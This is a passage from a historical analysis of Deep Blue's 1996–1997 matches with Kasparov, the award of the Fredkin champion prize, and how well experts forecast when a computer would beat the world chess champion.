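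The result also provides a rough check of the 1990 calculation. Deep Blue was about 133 times as fast as Deep Thought had been, which should have let it search 2.7 plies deeper and added about 550 points to its rating. It would then have been roughly 250 points stronger than Kasparov, with an expected score of nearly five points out of six. It scored two, too large a shortfall to attribute to luck. The new machine had played very little before the match, which may be part of the reason. But the result also fits Thompson's diminishing returns and Kasparov's claim that a great player could find a computer's weaknesses. After losing the first game, Kasparov scored four points from the next five games.

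Even so, Deep Blue's performance rating was only 120 points below Kasparov's rating, whereas Deep Thought's rating in 1989 had been 314 to 344 points below. At that rate of progress, a computer would have matched Kasparov between the middle of 1999 and early 2000. This estimate is very uncertain, because a performance rating over six games has a standard error of at least 100 points. Deep Blue could already have been close to Kasparov's equal, or still more than 200 points weaker.

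Kasparov wrote in 2017 that he had predicted the 4–2 score, according to The Forward. Deep Blue's builders decided that it already searched well enough. They more than doubled the number of chess chips, but spent most of their time before the rematch improving how the machine evaluated positions.

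## The champion prize, 1997: Deep Blue and Kasparov

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a rematch in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, fifteen months after Kasparov had won their first match 4–2. Like the first match, the rematch consisted of six games at tournament speed. The prize fund was $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four points. His rating had reached a record 2820, and shortly before the match he had won a tournament at Linares with 8.5 points out of 11. In July, Deep Blue's builders collected the $100,000 champion prize.

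### What IBM had changed

The 1997 machine had 480 chess chips, up from 216 in 1996, and each chip was slightly faster. IBM said that Deep Blue could now examine about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as in 1996. *Deep Blue* (2001), by the machine's builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, gives an average of 126 million for the match, counting only searches that lasted more than a minute. If a sixfold increase in speed added 200 rating points, doubling the speed added about 77. Kasparov had outperformed the machine by about 120 points in 1996, so extra speed alone would probably not have closed the gap.

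In theory, 480 chips could examine about a billion positions a second, the speed the team had planned in 1990, but they could not divide the work efficiently. The builders estimated that the system ran at 8% to 12% efficiency, so the 480 chips achieved about as much as 40 to 60 would have without any waste. The builders knew they could improve this but left that part of the program largely alone.

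The new chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. Some of the additions dealt with mistakes from the 1996 match, and others with weaknesses that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin found in practice games. Benjamin had an unusually good record against computers. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) reports that he won 14 games and drew five in the Harvard Cup, a series of fast games between grandmasters and programs, before his first loss in 1995. He had also beaten a 24-chip version of Deep Blue 2–0 before the first Kasparov match, which helped persuade the team to hire him.

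Before each search, Deep Blue's software set the value of each feature to suit the position on the board, much as Hitech's oracle had selected patterns. The builders chose most of these values by hand. For the pawns that shelter a king, they also used a learning method developed by their IBM colleague Gerald Tesauro, and found that the values they had chosen were too low. Hsu had argued in 1990 that speed alone could account for Hitech's rating, but by 1997 his team was spending most of its time on chess knowledge.

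The 24-chip version scored 2.5 points in six games against three grandmasters before the first match, and 3 points in four games against two other grandmasters before the second. These results are consistent with an improvement, but ten games are too few to measure it.

### The six games

White won all three decisive games, as the game records on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* show.

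| Game | Date | White | Result | Moves | Score, Deep Blue–Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 45 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 4 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 45 | 1–1 |
| 3 | 6 May | Kasparov | Draw | 48 | 1.5–1.5 |
| 4 | 7 May | Deep Blue | Draw | 56 | 2–2 |
| 5 | 10 May | Kasparov | Draw | 49 | 2.5–2.5 |
| 6 | 11 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 19 | 3.5–2.5 |

Kasparov opened the first game quietly and built a small advantage. Deep Blue suddenly opened the position, but Kasparov had foreseen the complications. He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, a kind of trade that programs often misjudged, and his advancing pawns won the game. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn after the queens were traded. A bug made it choose its 44th move at random. According to some accounts, Kasparov mistook this move for the result of very deep calculation,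 but he denies that it affected his play the next day.

In the second game Kasparov chose a passive defence that kept the position closed, the usual approach against computers, but Deep Blue slowly increased the pressure until he resigned. Chess players on the internet soon found that he could have drawn the game by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent can't escape. His assistants waited to tell him until he had drunk a glass of wine at lunch. He thought for five minutes and then agreed. Schaeffer and Plaat call the final position a draw, while the Chessprogramming wiki describes it only as "possibly drawn".

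Kasparov had chances to win each of the next three games. He had a dominating position in the third, but he gave up a pawn and never came close to winning after the exchange of queens. In the fourth, he was short of time when he reached an endgame that looked winning, and he missed at least one way to win it. Many experts watching expected him to win the fifth, but Deep Blue let one of his pawns advance almost to the last rank, attacked his king instead, and drew by perpetual check.

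The sixth game lasted about an hour. Kasparov played the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely used, and on his seventh move he attacked a knight with a pawn. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a different pawn, which left Kasparov's king stuck in the centre, and he resigned 11 moves later.

Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had simply played two standard moves in the wrong order. In 2018 Kasparov gave another explanation, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki. He said he had known the sacrifice was very strong but had expected Deep Blue to retreat, because computers did not give up a piece for a pawn unless they could calculate a definite gain. When the machine captured immediately, he concluded that its team had already put the move into its opening book.

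That is plausible. Benjamin and three other grandmasters had prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and the team could make last-minute changes before each game. Deep Blue could also play an opening move without any search if the games in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games clearly favoured it. Kasparov's seventh move was a well-known mistake, so the database may well have included the right reply. Either way, much of Deep Blue's advantage in the deciding game came from stored human knowledge of the opening.

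### The award

Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane received the champion prize on 29 July 1997, eleven weeks after the last game, at the national conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Providence, Rhode Island. The three men split the $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. They said the worldwide debate over the match had surprised them, and Hsu told people who feared the future that "a computer is a tool".

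IBM kept the $700,000 from the match for its research funds, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, whereas the Fredkin Prize went to the builders themselves. Peterson described the winners as a team led by Chung-Jen Tan of IBM, but Tan did not share the award, and neither did Benjamin or the former students who had helped build Deep Thought and had since left the project. The Computer History Museum's photograph *Deep Blue Team receiving Fredkin prize* (1997) also names only Hsu, Campbell and Hoane as recipients.

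Kasparov declined to attend, saying he would be on vacation, according to GameSpot's *Deep Blue Team Wins, Again*. GameSpot also wrote that the prize was for the first computer to beat a grandmaster. If that had been the condition, Deep Thought would have won the $100,000 in 1988.

It is not clear who formally approved the award. Hans Berliner had published the rules in 1991, and news reports call it Carnegie Mellon's prize but name no judges. According to dblp, Tony Marsland wrote "A Report on the Fredkin Prize for Computer Chess" for the computer-chess association's journal that year. The decision was easier than for the two earlier prizes because there was no rating to calculate and no other program had a claim.

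### Did the match satisfy the rule?

Campbell and colleagues write that they won the prize for beating the human world champion "in a regulation match". The match fits a plain reading of that phrase. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, the usual tournament limit, and the match took place under the auspices of the Association for Computing Machinery, according to the introduction to articles by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997). Objections to the award concern what else a regulation match should involve.

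One objection is that six games were too few, since a world championship match could last 24. But the known descriptions of the rule include no minimum, and Kasparov had twice agreed to six games. When he won the first match, Deep Blue's builders could not have claimed that it was too short to count. The fund could have insisted on a longer match, but it had no reason to add that condition after the machine had won.

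Another objection is that, as *A Match for All Seasons* (Chabris, 2002) points out, Kasparov's title was not at stake. FIDE recognised a different champion, Anatoly Karpov. This would have been a serious problem under the earliest descriptions of the prize, which referred to winning the world championship. The later wording required only that a program beat the champion, and Kasparov, who had the highest rating in the world, was the natural choice.

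Schaeffer and Plaat complained that IBM had bought its match with Kasparov instead of earning it, because a human challenger had to qualify by beating other leading players. That is true, but FIDE had agreed in 1981 that computers would have separate championships, so no machine could have won the prize if the rule had required it to qualify in the usual way.

IBM's team also changed the program between games, as the match rules allowed. Before each game, they chose Deep Blue's openings based on the score and earlier games with the same colour, and they corrected weaknesses that the match had exposed. Kasparov also had help between games, from the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian and from Frederic Friedel. The changes would be a problem if the prize required a machine to play the whole match without any human guidance, but none of the published descriptions of the prize includes that condition.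 The terms of the 1996 match had allowed IBM to change the program even during a game.

IBM's role as both opponent and sponsor is a better reason for concern. It controlled the venue, and Schaeffer and Plaat note that it paid all the supposedly impartial people involved. They do not doubt the officials' integrity, and add that Kasparov had not objected to the same arrangement in 1996, when he won. After the 1997 match, Kasparov wrote that IBM's control had created a hostile atmosphere, but also, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions." An independent organiser would have been better for everyone, including IBM, because Kasparov was about to accuse it of cheating.

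### The suspicion about the second game

After the third game, Kasparov raised the possibility that a person had chosen one or more of Deep Blue's moves. If so, the machine would not have beaten him on its own, and the award would have been a mistake. His suspicion centred on Deep Blue's 37th move in the second game. The machine could have won material by moving its queen forward, but this would have given Kasparov good counterplay. Instead, it moved a bishop to the centre, which left him with almost none.

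Kasparov said only the best players in the world could have found this bishop move. He could not understand how the same machine had then overlooked the "easy" draw at the end of the game. IBM denied cheating, and Campbell was furious at the suggestion.

Schaeffer and Plaat had a simple explanation for both moves. Deep Blue first rated the queen move highest, but its score for that move fell as it searched deeper. The program was designed to take extra time when this happened, so it spent about 15 minutes on the decision, five times its usual allowance, and found that the bishop move kept its gains without the drawbacks. It could search deep enough to see the consequences of the bishop move, but the drawing line at the end of the game, which Kasparov also missed, was slightly too long.

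Campbell and colleagues report that in three minutes Deep Blue could examine every line to about 12 plies. Like Deep Thought, it searched forcing lines much further, but now each forced reply added credit that the program could later use to search deeper. The builders afterwards tested the position before the disputed move on a smaller version of the machine and estimated that a 12-ply search followed some lines to between 29 and 39 plies.

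They also explain why Deep Blue had handled its rooks so well earlier in the game. Most programs assign little value to a rook behind one of their own pawns, because the pawn blocks its path. The new chips gave the rook about half the value of an open path if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn and move out of the way. In the second game Deep Blue put both rooks behind such a pawn and waited more than ten moves before capturing. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the game. The delay could easily have looked human to someone who didn't know about the feature.

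Chabris, a psychologist and chess master, was in Deep Blue's control room throughout the match and writes that nobody intervened. During the match, Kasparov obtained an agreement that IBM would print and seal the logs of the machine's calculations. Later that month he complained that he still had not received complete printouts, but IBM eventually published the logs on the internet. Because the logs came from IBM, they could not have satisfied someone who thought the company was willing to cheat. IBM's delay in releasing them needlessly prolonged the suspicion.

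The best independent evidence comes from Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he recalls checking all the 1997 games a few years after the match with Fritz, a commercial program, on an ordinary laptop. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue about nine times out of ten when the choice depended on deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better move when it depended on positional judgement. Kasparov had written in Time soon after the match that no other program could correctly judge the critical position from the second game. Kramnik doesn't discuss the disputed move separately, so his test isn't conclusive. But it suggests that a computer could play as Deep Blue did, and together with Chabris's account and the technical explanations, it makes secret human help very unlikely.

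### How much six games can show

Deep Blue could deserve the prize and still be weaker than Kasparov, because six games leave a lot to chance. Suppose two equally strong players draw half their games, so each has a 25% chance of winning any particular game. Each game is then equivalent to two tosses of a fair coin, with half a point awarded for each toss. A player needs at least seven of the 12 half-points to win a six-game match. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 1,586 give a particular player seven or more, so that player wins the match about 39% of the time. Another 924 (23%) give a tie.

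The same method works for unequal players if each half-point goes to the machine with a probability p equal to its expected score. The chance that the machine wins the match is

P = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k half-points out of 12. For a machine 100 rating points weaker than the champion, p is 0.36 and P is about 10%. (With draws fixed at exactly half the games, the answer is 9%. In this version they fall to 46%.)

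| Machine's rating compared with the champion's | Chance of winning the match | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points lower | 1% | 3% |
| 100 points lower | 10% | 14% |
| 50 points lower | 21% | 20% |
| Equal | 39% | 23% |
| 50 points higher | 59% | 20% |
| 100 points higher | 76% | 14% |

Deep Blue's victory is strong evidence that it was not 200 rating points weaker than Kasparov, but only moderate evidence that it was not 100 points weaker. A score of 3.5–2.5 would occur about 19% of the time between equal players, 7% if the machine was 100 points weaker and 21% if it was 100 points stronger. The match therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Deep Blue was Kasparov's equal or clearly better than him.

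Deep Blue's performance rating in 1997 was about 58 points above Kasparov's rating, with a standard error of about 100. In 1996 it had been about 120 points below, and the doubled speed should have reduced that deficit to around 40 even without the better evaluation. The two matches suggest that the 1997 machine was roughly Kasparov's equal under the match conditions. Kasparov led 6.5–5.5 over all 12 games, but half of them were against the weaker 1996 machine.

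The calculation also assumes that the result of one game does not affect the next, which is doubtful for a human player. Kasparov wrote that the second game "left a scar" and kept him from concentrating fully afterwards. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he already looked beaten after the fourth, when the score was level. If one bad defeat harmed his play for the rest of the match, the six games provided less evidence than six independent games would have.

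The match was also close enough for a single mistake to decide it. If Kasparov had played on and drawn the second game, and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that he had played the better chess but failed to convert his opportunities. But converting an advantage is part of playing well, and Deep Blue's accurate defense made that difficult. Deep Blue had also missed a draw in the first game.

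### Preparation and the missing rematch

A better argument that Kasparov was the stronger player is that he had little to prepare with. IBM refused to let him study Deep Blue's recent games. The full 1996 machine had played only six games at tournament speed, all against him, and its successor had played none in public. In 1989 he had been able to study 50 of Deep Thought's games. Deep Blue's team could study games from his whole career.

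Kasparov prepared in 1997 by studying commercial programs, and did not believe Deep Blue could play much better than they did. He planned to avoid early confrontation, manoeuvre slowly and wait for positional mistakes. The plan worked perfectly in the first game and, he wrote, "never again for the rest of the match". It also led him into openings he seldom played, so he gave up much of his own knowledge. According to Campbell and colleagues, none of the openings they had prepared specifically for him came up.

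Knowing how machines played could make a large difference. The veteran grandmaster David Bronstein lost to Hitech at the 1990 Aegon tournament, an annual Dutch event in which people played only computers. He then studied how to play against computers, and in 1992 and 1993 he scored 11.5 points out of 12 there, including a win over Hitech. The programs at Aegon were much weaker than Deep Blue, so Kasparov could not have expected a similar improvement. But if preparation had raised his performance by even 50 rating points, it would have cut an otherwise equal opponent's chance of winning the match from 39% to 21%.

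None of this affects the award, because the prize did not require IBM to publish its machine's games or agree to a rematch. In Time magazine, Kasparov challenged IBM to ten games over 20 days that autumn, with an independent organiser and all the money going to the winner. He also wanted to see the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent. IBM declined and retired the machine. Chabris blames both sides for failing to agree, and reports that many people regarded the result as a fluke because the margin was only one game.

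IBM had good commercial reasons to stop. It estimated that the match had brought it $500 million in free publicity, and playing again could only hurt it. The decision left open whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, though the ten-game rematch he wanted might not have settled that either. A machine rated 100 points below the champion would still win a ten-game match about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for a six-game match. The rematch would have been a better test mainly because Kasparov would have seen Deep Blue's games.

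### Later matches

Kramnik played Deep Fritz, a more powerful version of the program he had used on his laptop, in Bahrain in October 2002. He took an early lead but then lost two games, one through a terrible blunder and the other, according to Chabris, by resigning in a position he could have drawn, just as Kasparov had. The match ended 4–4, and most experts still considered Kramnik the stronger player. In 2003 Kasparov also drew a match with a version of Fritz. Five or six years after Deep Blue's victory, the best players were still drawing matches against the best programs.

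In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. It examined about 8 million positions a second, about a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average in 1997, but it chose what to search much more efficiently. Kramnik thinks people could still occasionally beat the best programs for two or three years after the match, but had no chance by about 2010.

These results showed that a computer could become stronger than the world champion, but not that Deep Blue already was in 1997, since the later programs were different and ran on different hardware. Kramnik has said he is "absolutely convinced" that Kasparov was still much the stronger player and lost because his nerves failed him. That may overstate the gap, given how even the two sides' results were. Müller and Schaeffer title their chapter on each period of computer chess with an approximate rating, which for 1996 and 1997 is 2750. If that was Deep Blue's true strength,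 it was 70 points weaker than Kasparov and had about a 16% chance of winning the match.

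## How the forecasts compare with the dates

Belle's builders collected the master prize in October 1983. Deep Thought met the condition for the intermediate prize in late 1988, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. Nearly all the surviving forecasts are about beating the world champion. No dated forecast of when a program would win either of the smaller prizes has turned up, although three people made predictions about similar levels of play.

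According to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, David Levy doubted in 1973 that a program would gain the international master title before 2000, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He was literally right about the title because FIDE did not give titles to machines, but by the end of 1988 Deep Thought was beating international masters.

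Steven Edwards did better. In the 1993 discussion among Phelps, Whitley and others, he recalled betting $50 in 1985 that a program would reach senior master, a rating of 2400, before the end of 1990. Hitech did so in July 1988. Edwards then staked his winnings on a program reaching world champion level, by rating or by winning a match, by the end of 1995. No program had won such a match by then.

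The third prediction was Kasparov's "No way" in January 1988 to the idea of a computer defeating a grandmaster before 2000.

### The forecasts

Berliner wrote in 1988 that other analysts had also found a gain of about 45 rating points a year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil may have been one of them. According to the blog post *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002), he used the same rate in a book he wrote between 1986 and 1989, treated the best human rating as fixed, and also arrived at 1998.

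In the table, "early" means the predicted date came before the actual one. A forecast that set a deadline counts as right if the event happened by that deadline.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Predicted date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 1973 | International master title | Not before 2000 | Never awarded | Right as worded |
| Edwards | 1985 | Rating of 2400 | By end of 1990 | July 1988 | Right |
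| Kasparov | January 1988 | Win over a grandmaster | Not before 2000 | September 1988 | At least 11 years late |
| Berliner | August 1982 | Champion prize | About 1990 | May 1997 | 7 years early |
| Hyatt | August 1982 | Champion prize | Within 20 years | May 1997 | Right |
| Mednis | August 1982 | Champion prize | Never | May 1997 | Wrong |
| Newborn | 1984 | Champion prize | 1989 | May 1997 | 8 years early |
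| Levy | 1986 | Champion prize | 1994 | May 1997 | 3 years early |
| Kurzweil | 1986–1989 | Champion prize | 1998 | May 1997 | 1 year late |
| Berliner | September 1988 | Champion prize | 1998 | May 1997 | 1 year late |
| Berliner | January 1989 | Champion prize | About 1992 | May 1997 | 5 years early |
| Edmonton survey, median | May 1989 | Champion prize | About 2000 | May 1997 | 3 years late |
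| McCarthy | June 1989 | Champion prize | Plausible within 10 years | May 1997 | Right |
| Adams | February 1990 | Champion prize | Within 4 years | May 1997 | About 3 years early |
| Hsu and colleagues | October 1990 | Champion prize | "Perhaps as soon as 1992" | May 1997 | 5 years early |
| Hyatt | March 1993 | Champion prize | 2010–2020 | May 1997 | 13 to 23 years late |

Six of these forecasts for the champion prize were too early. In five of them, the forecaster allowed only about 30% to 55% of the time the prize took to win. In 1982, for example, Berliner expected it to take about eight years, and it took almost fifteen. The exception was Levy's 1986 forecast, which came from extending a line through past ratings. He allowed about eight years, and it took eleven.

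The range of forecasts was as wide in 1993 as it had been in 1982, even though programs had by then won both smaller prizes and the match was only four years away. Seven people in the 1993 discussion predicted when a program would win a match against the champion or play at the champion's level. Their answers were 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2010–2020, 2020 and never. The median answer, 2008, was 11 years late. Two of the seven guessed correctly that the champion would first lose a single game in 1996.

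### Limits of the scoring

The sixteen forecasts are a small sample, and they are not independent. Berliner made three of them. His 1998 forecast and Kurzweil's used the same rate of progress, so their agreement is little more convincing than one forecast alone.

None of the forecasters gave a probability. In 1982 Berliner told Kristof that a computer would certainly win the prize that century and guessed about 1990. His confident statement was right and his guess was seven years off, so his score depends on which one counts. Hyatt said "probably" within 20 years. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. If Hyatt meant 60%, his penalty is 0.16, and if he meant 90%, it is 0.01. His 20-year window was also wide enough that a win in 1983 would have made him right.

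After watching Lawson play Deep Thought in January 1989, Levy said he would happily bet Berliner £100,000 that no machine would beat the champion within three years. At even odds, he must have put the chance of a machine doing so below 50%. Edwards's second bet, also at even odds, suggests he thought there was at least a 50% chance of a champion-level program by the end of 1995.

The surviving forecasts are also not a fair sample, because journalists look for striking quotations and later writers remember predictions that were either very good or very bad. The best-known bad one is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted a computer champion within ten years. *ComputerChess History* cites it as an example of the field's early optimism. Rocks's newspaper column *'Deep Thought' in chess* (1989) called the programmers' past predictions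 "wildly optimistic" but noted that the chess writers who said "never" had been wrong too. The Edmonton survey avoids much of this bias because it put the same question to 43 people at one event, though Whitley's summary gives only five of their answers.

Paul Hsieh, another contributor in 1993, was close on the date but wrong about the winner. He guessed "1996 or so", about a year early, and was willing to bet that a commercial program would win, not Deep Blue.

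The largest problem is vague wording. "Defeat the champion" could mean winning one game, a short match or a long one. Marsland's 1991 forecast specified a match of 12 games, so strictly speaking, Deep Blue's six-game victory in 1997 didn't resolve it. Whitley thought the survey was asking when a computer would be demonstrably superior to the champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates this to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list and passed Kasparov's record of 2851. By that standard, the survey's average answer of 2005 was one year early, and Berliner's 1998 was eight years early.

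Soon after the match, Levy (1997) compared two decades of predictions with the result. He also tested two extrapolations, one based on search speed and the other on the yearly gain in strength. He placed Deep Blue among the world's four best players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, so he did not regard the match as proof that Deep Blue was the strongest.

### Projecting from the smaller prizes

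Someone who had seen both smaller prizes won could have projected a date for the third from the ratings:

date = starting date + (target rating − starting rating) / points gained per year

The target is about 2850, which Hsu calculated as Kasparov's 1988 level on the American scale. Berliner gave Belle's rating as 2203. Deep Thought's rating in November 1988, just over five years later, was 2551, a gain of 348 points, or about 70 a year. At that rate, Deep Thought's successors would have gained the remaining 299 points by early 1993, four years before Deep Blue won.

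The forecast date depends on the starting rating and the assumed rate of improvement. The table uses three ratings available in December 1988, with Berliner's long-run rate of 45 points a year and the faster rate from Belle to Deep Thought.

| Starting point | Rating | Reaches 2850 at 45 points a year | Reaches 2850 at 70 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitech, July 1988 | 2405 | Mid-1998 | Late 1994 |
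| Deep Thought, published rating | 2551 | Mid-1995 | Early 1993 |
| Deep Thought, performance over 25 games | 2660 | Early 1993 | Mid-1991 |

These dates span seven years, though all of them are based on accurate records of the same programs. Deep Thought was the best machine, so it was a more natural starting point than Hitech, but its published rating was probably too low and its performance rating over 25 games too high.

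The rate of 70 points a year is also uncertain because it depends on just two machines. If Cray Blitz's 2258 in 1981 marks the first master-level program instead of Belle's award in 1983, the rate falls to about 40 points a year and the projected date moves to 1996. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it doesn't show how far the next point might be from it.

Based on the prize conditions and dates alone, programs went from 2200 to 2500 in about five years, or 59 points a year. At that rate, they would have gained the remaining 350 points by late 1994. This forecast is two and a half years early, which is closer than Berliner's guess in 1982 or the builders' forecast in 1990, and about as close as the median answer at Edmonton.

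Forecasts made after the second prize were not necessarily better than one that could have been calculated after the first. By Berliner's figures, the best rating had risen from about 1440 in 1966 or 1967 to 2203 in 1983, which is also about 45 points a year. Extending that line to 2850 gives early 1998. Karpov was champion in 1983, with a rating about 50 points below Kasparov's in 1988, so a forecaster using his level would have arrived at 1997. Deep Thought's rapid rise made a shorter wait seem reasonable, but anyone who adopted the faster rate made a worse forecast.

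Waiting for more results would have made the forecast more accurate. By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought's rating was 2552, only one point higher than in 1988. A machine that gained 45 points a year from the summer of 1990 would reach 2850 in early 1997. When Hsu and colleagues reported the 1990 rating, they were predicting success as soon as 1992.

### Where the extra years went

Kasparov's FIDE rating rose from about 2760 at the end of 1988 to 2820 in 1997, while the programmers were catching up. Those 60 points delay the projected date by about 16 months if computers gain 45 points a year, or 10 months if they gain 70. At the slower rate, the projection from Deep Thought's published rating moves from mid-1995 to late 1996.

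The new hardware took much longer than its builders had planned. Chabris judged in *The Last Human Champion?* (1996) that the 1992 target was too ambitious for a team of three. Thomas Anantharaman left in late 1990 and Joseph Hoane joined in 1991, while Hsu worked on the chip by himself for years. The project was nearly cancelled more than once. The team began a final push in November 1994 and sent the finished design to the manufacturer in July 1995. The first chips arrived that September, but a serious bug made the machine lose a game to Xie Jun, the women's world champion, and the team had to have a second version made. The complete system was available only about two weeks before the 1996 match, and the program still failed about once every four hours.

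Meanwhile, the team used an interim machine, Deep Thought II, which searched three to five million positions a second, four to seven times as many as the original. If a sixfold increase in speed was worth 200 points, the interim machine should have been rated between about 2700 and 2760. Regan cites a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts it near 2700 in both 1991 and 1994. Progress was therefore well below 45 points a year for several years, until Deep Blue brought a large increase in speed. A straight-line forecast can't predict when such a jump will come, because that depends on when someone finishes the machine.

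The team also had to arrange a match. It proposed one to Kasparov in December 1994, and the two sides agreed in principle by February 1995, a year before they played. Deep Blue lost, and the rematch came 15 months later. These two matches were a program's only chances to win the prize between 1990 and the end of 1997. Even if Deep Blue had become Kasparov's equal in the autumn of 1996, the award would still have come in 1997.

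The known delays don't show which rate was the better choice in 1988, because they are compatible with both. The slower rate, adjusted for Kasparov's improvement, gives late 1996, and the match schedule can account for the last few months. The rate of 70 points a year leaves a longer delay, which the slow hardware could explain.

### Skill and luck in Berliner's forecast

Berliner's best decision in September 1988 was to measure progress over 22 years. Later estimates of the long-run rate are similar, although they use different programs and rating scales. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) reports that computer ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, about 46 points a year. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives an average gain of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019. In an article for ChessBase, Jonathan Schaeffer describes a rise from roughly 1400 in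 1970 to almost 4000 about fifty years later, around 50 points a year. Applied to Hitech's 2405, these rates give dates between 1997 and 2000. Berliner's method would therefore have given roughly the right period even with somewhat different data.

He was lucky to come within a year. His calculation began with a rating of 1440 for MacHack VI. Schaeffer reports that Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the program, believed its official rating was 1523. Starting from 1523 lowers the rate of improvement to 40 points a year and moves the forecast to late 1999.

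Two omissions in Berliner's forecast also partly cancelled out. He started from Hitech's rating, although Deep Thought would prove much stronger within months. Using Deep Thought's rating instead makes the predicted date about three years earlier. He also made no explicit allowance for improvement by the champion, and adding one makes the date more than a year later. With both corrections his method gives late 1996, which would still have been a good forecast, but he did not publish that calculation.

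Berliner also changed his forecast. By January 1989 he was telling Lawson that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov in about three years. Deep Thought's success was a good reason to revise the date, but a machine that started from its published rating and gained 45 points a year, the long-run rate, would not have reached 2850 until mid-1995. Reaching it by early 1992 would have required about 95 points a year. If Berliner was thinking of the 2660 performance, about 60 points a year would have been enough, still well above the long-run rate.

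Berliner's published research soon suggested the opposite. Regan quotes a 1990 paper in which Berliner and three co-authors reported experiments with programs playing against themselves and concluded that searching deeper without adding knowledge would not produce a champion "in any foreseeable time". One co-author, Murray Campbell, also co-wrote the Scientific American article that predicted success as soon as 1992. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the article described plans for other improvements as well as extra speed, but they show how little the experts agreed on what was still missing. Regan places Deep Blue's eventual strength between the two projections.

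The match result was partly luck. If Deep Blue and Kasparov were equally strong, Deep Blue had only about a 39% chance of winning in 1997. If it had failed, IBM might have tried again within a year or two, or it might have stopped. No program beat the reigning champion in another regulation match until 2006. If that had been the first such victory, Berliner's forecast would have been eight years early.

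Berliner therefore deserves credit for a method that predicted the late 1990s. Levy made a similar projection in 1986 and arrived at 1994, which suggests that an error of about three years was normal for this method.

### How long machines took to pass human players

Researchers have since used chess to study how long machines take to progress from beginner level to better than any human. AI Impacts estimates about 49 years, from a program rated around 800 in 1957 to Rybka in 2006. The 1957 rating comes from Moravec, who did not give a source for it. Ending the period with Deep Blue's victory instead would shorten it to 40 years. Progress was fairly steady by this group's measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the best rating on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018 and found none equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump,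 in 2008, was equal to four years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares an engine rating of 3643 in 2024 with Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. By the Elo formula, the engine should score 98.8% against him, but this figure is only approximate because engines earn such ratings mainly against one another.

How long chess programs took to cross the human range depended on both hardware and software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* associates each tenfold increase in computing power with 242 rating points, and finds that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings. But software improved over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to hardware may have come from better programming. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tests this by estimating how well a much later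 program, Stockfish 8, would have played on old computers. By this estimate, it would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994, so with better software a program could have reached the champion's level before Deep Blue did, and without a supercomputer. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, took the decades of gradual progress in chess as evidence that AI may also take considerable time to cross the human range in other fields. She cautioned that board games could be exceptions, and that progress might be faster where it depends more on better algorithms or training data than on hardware.
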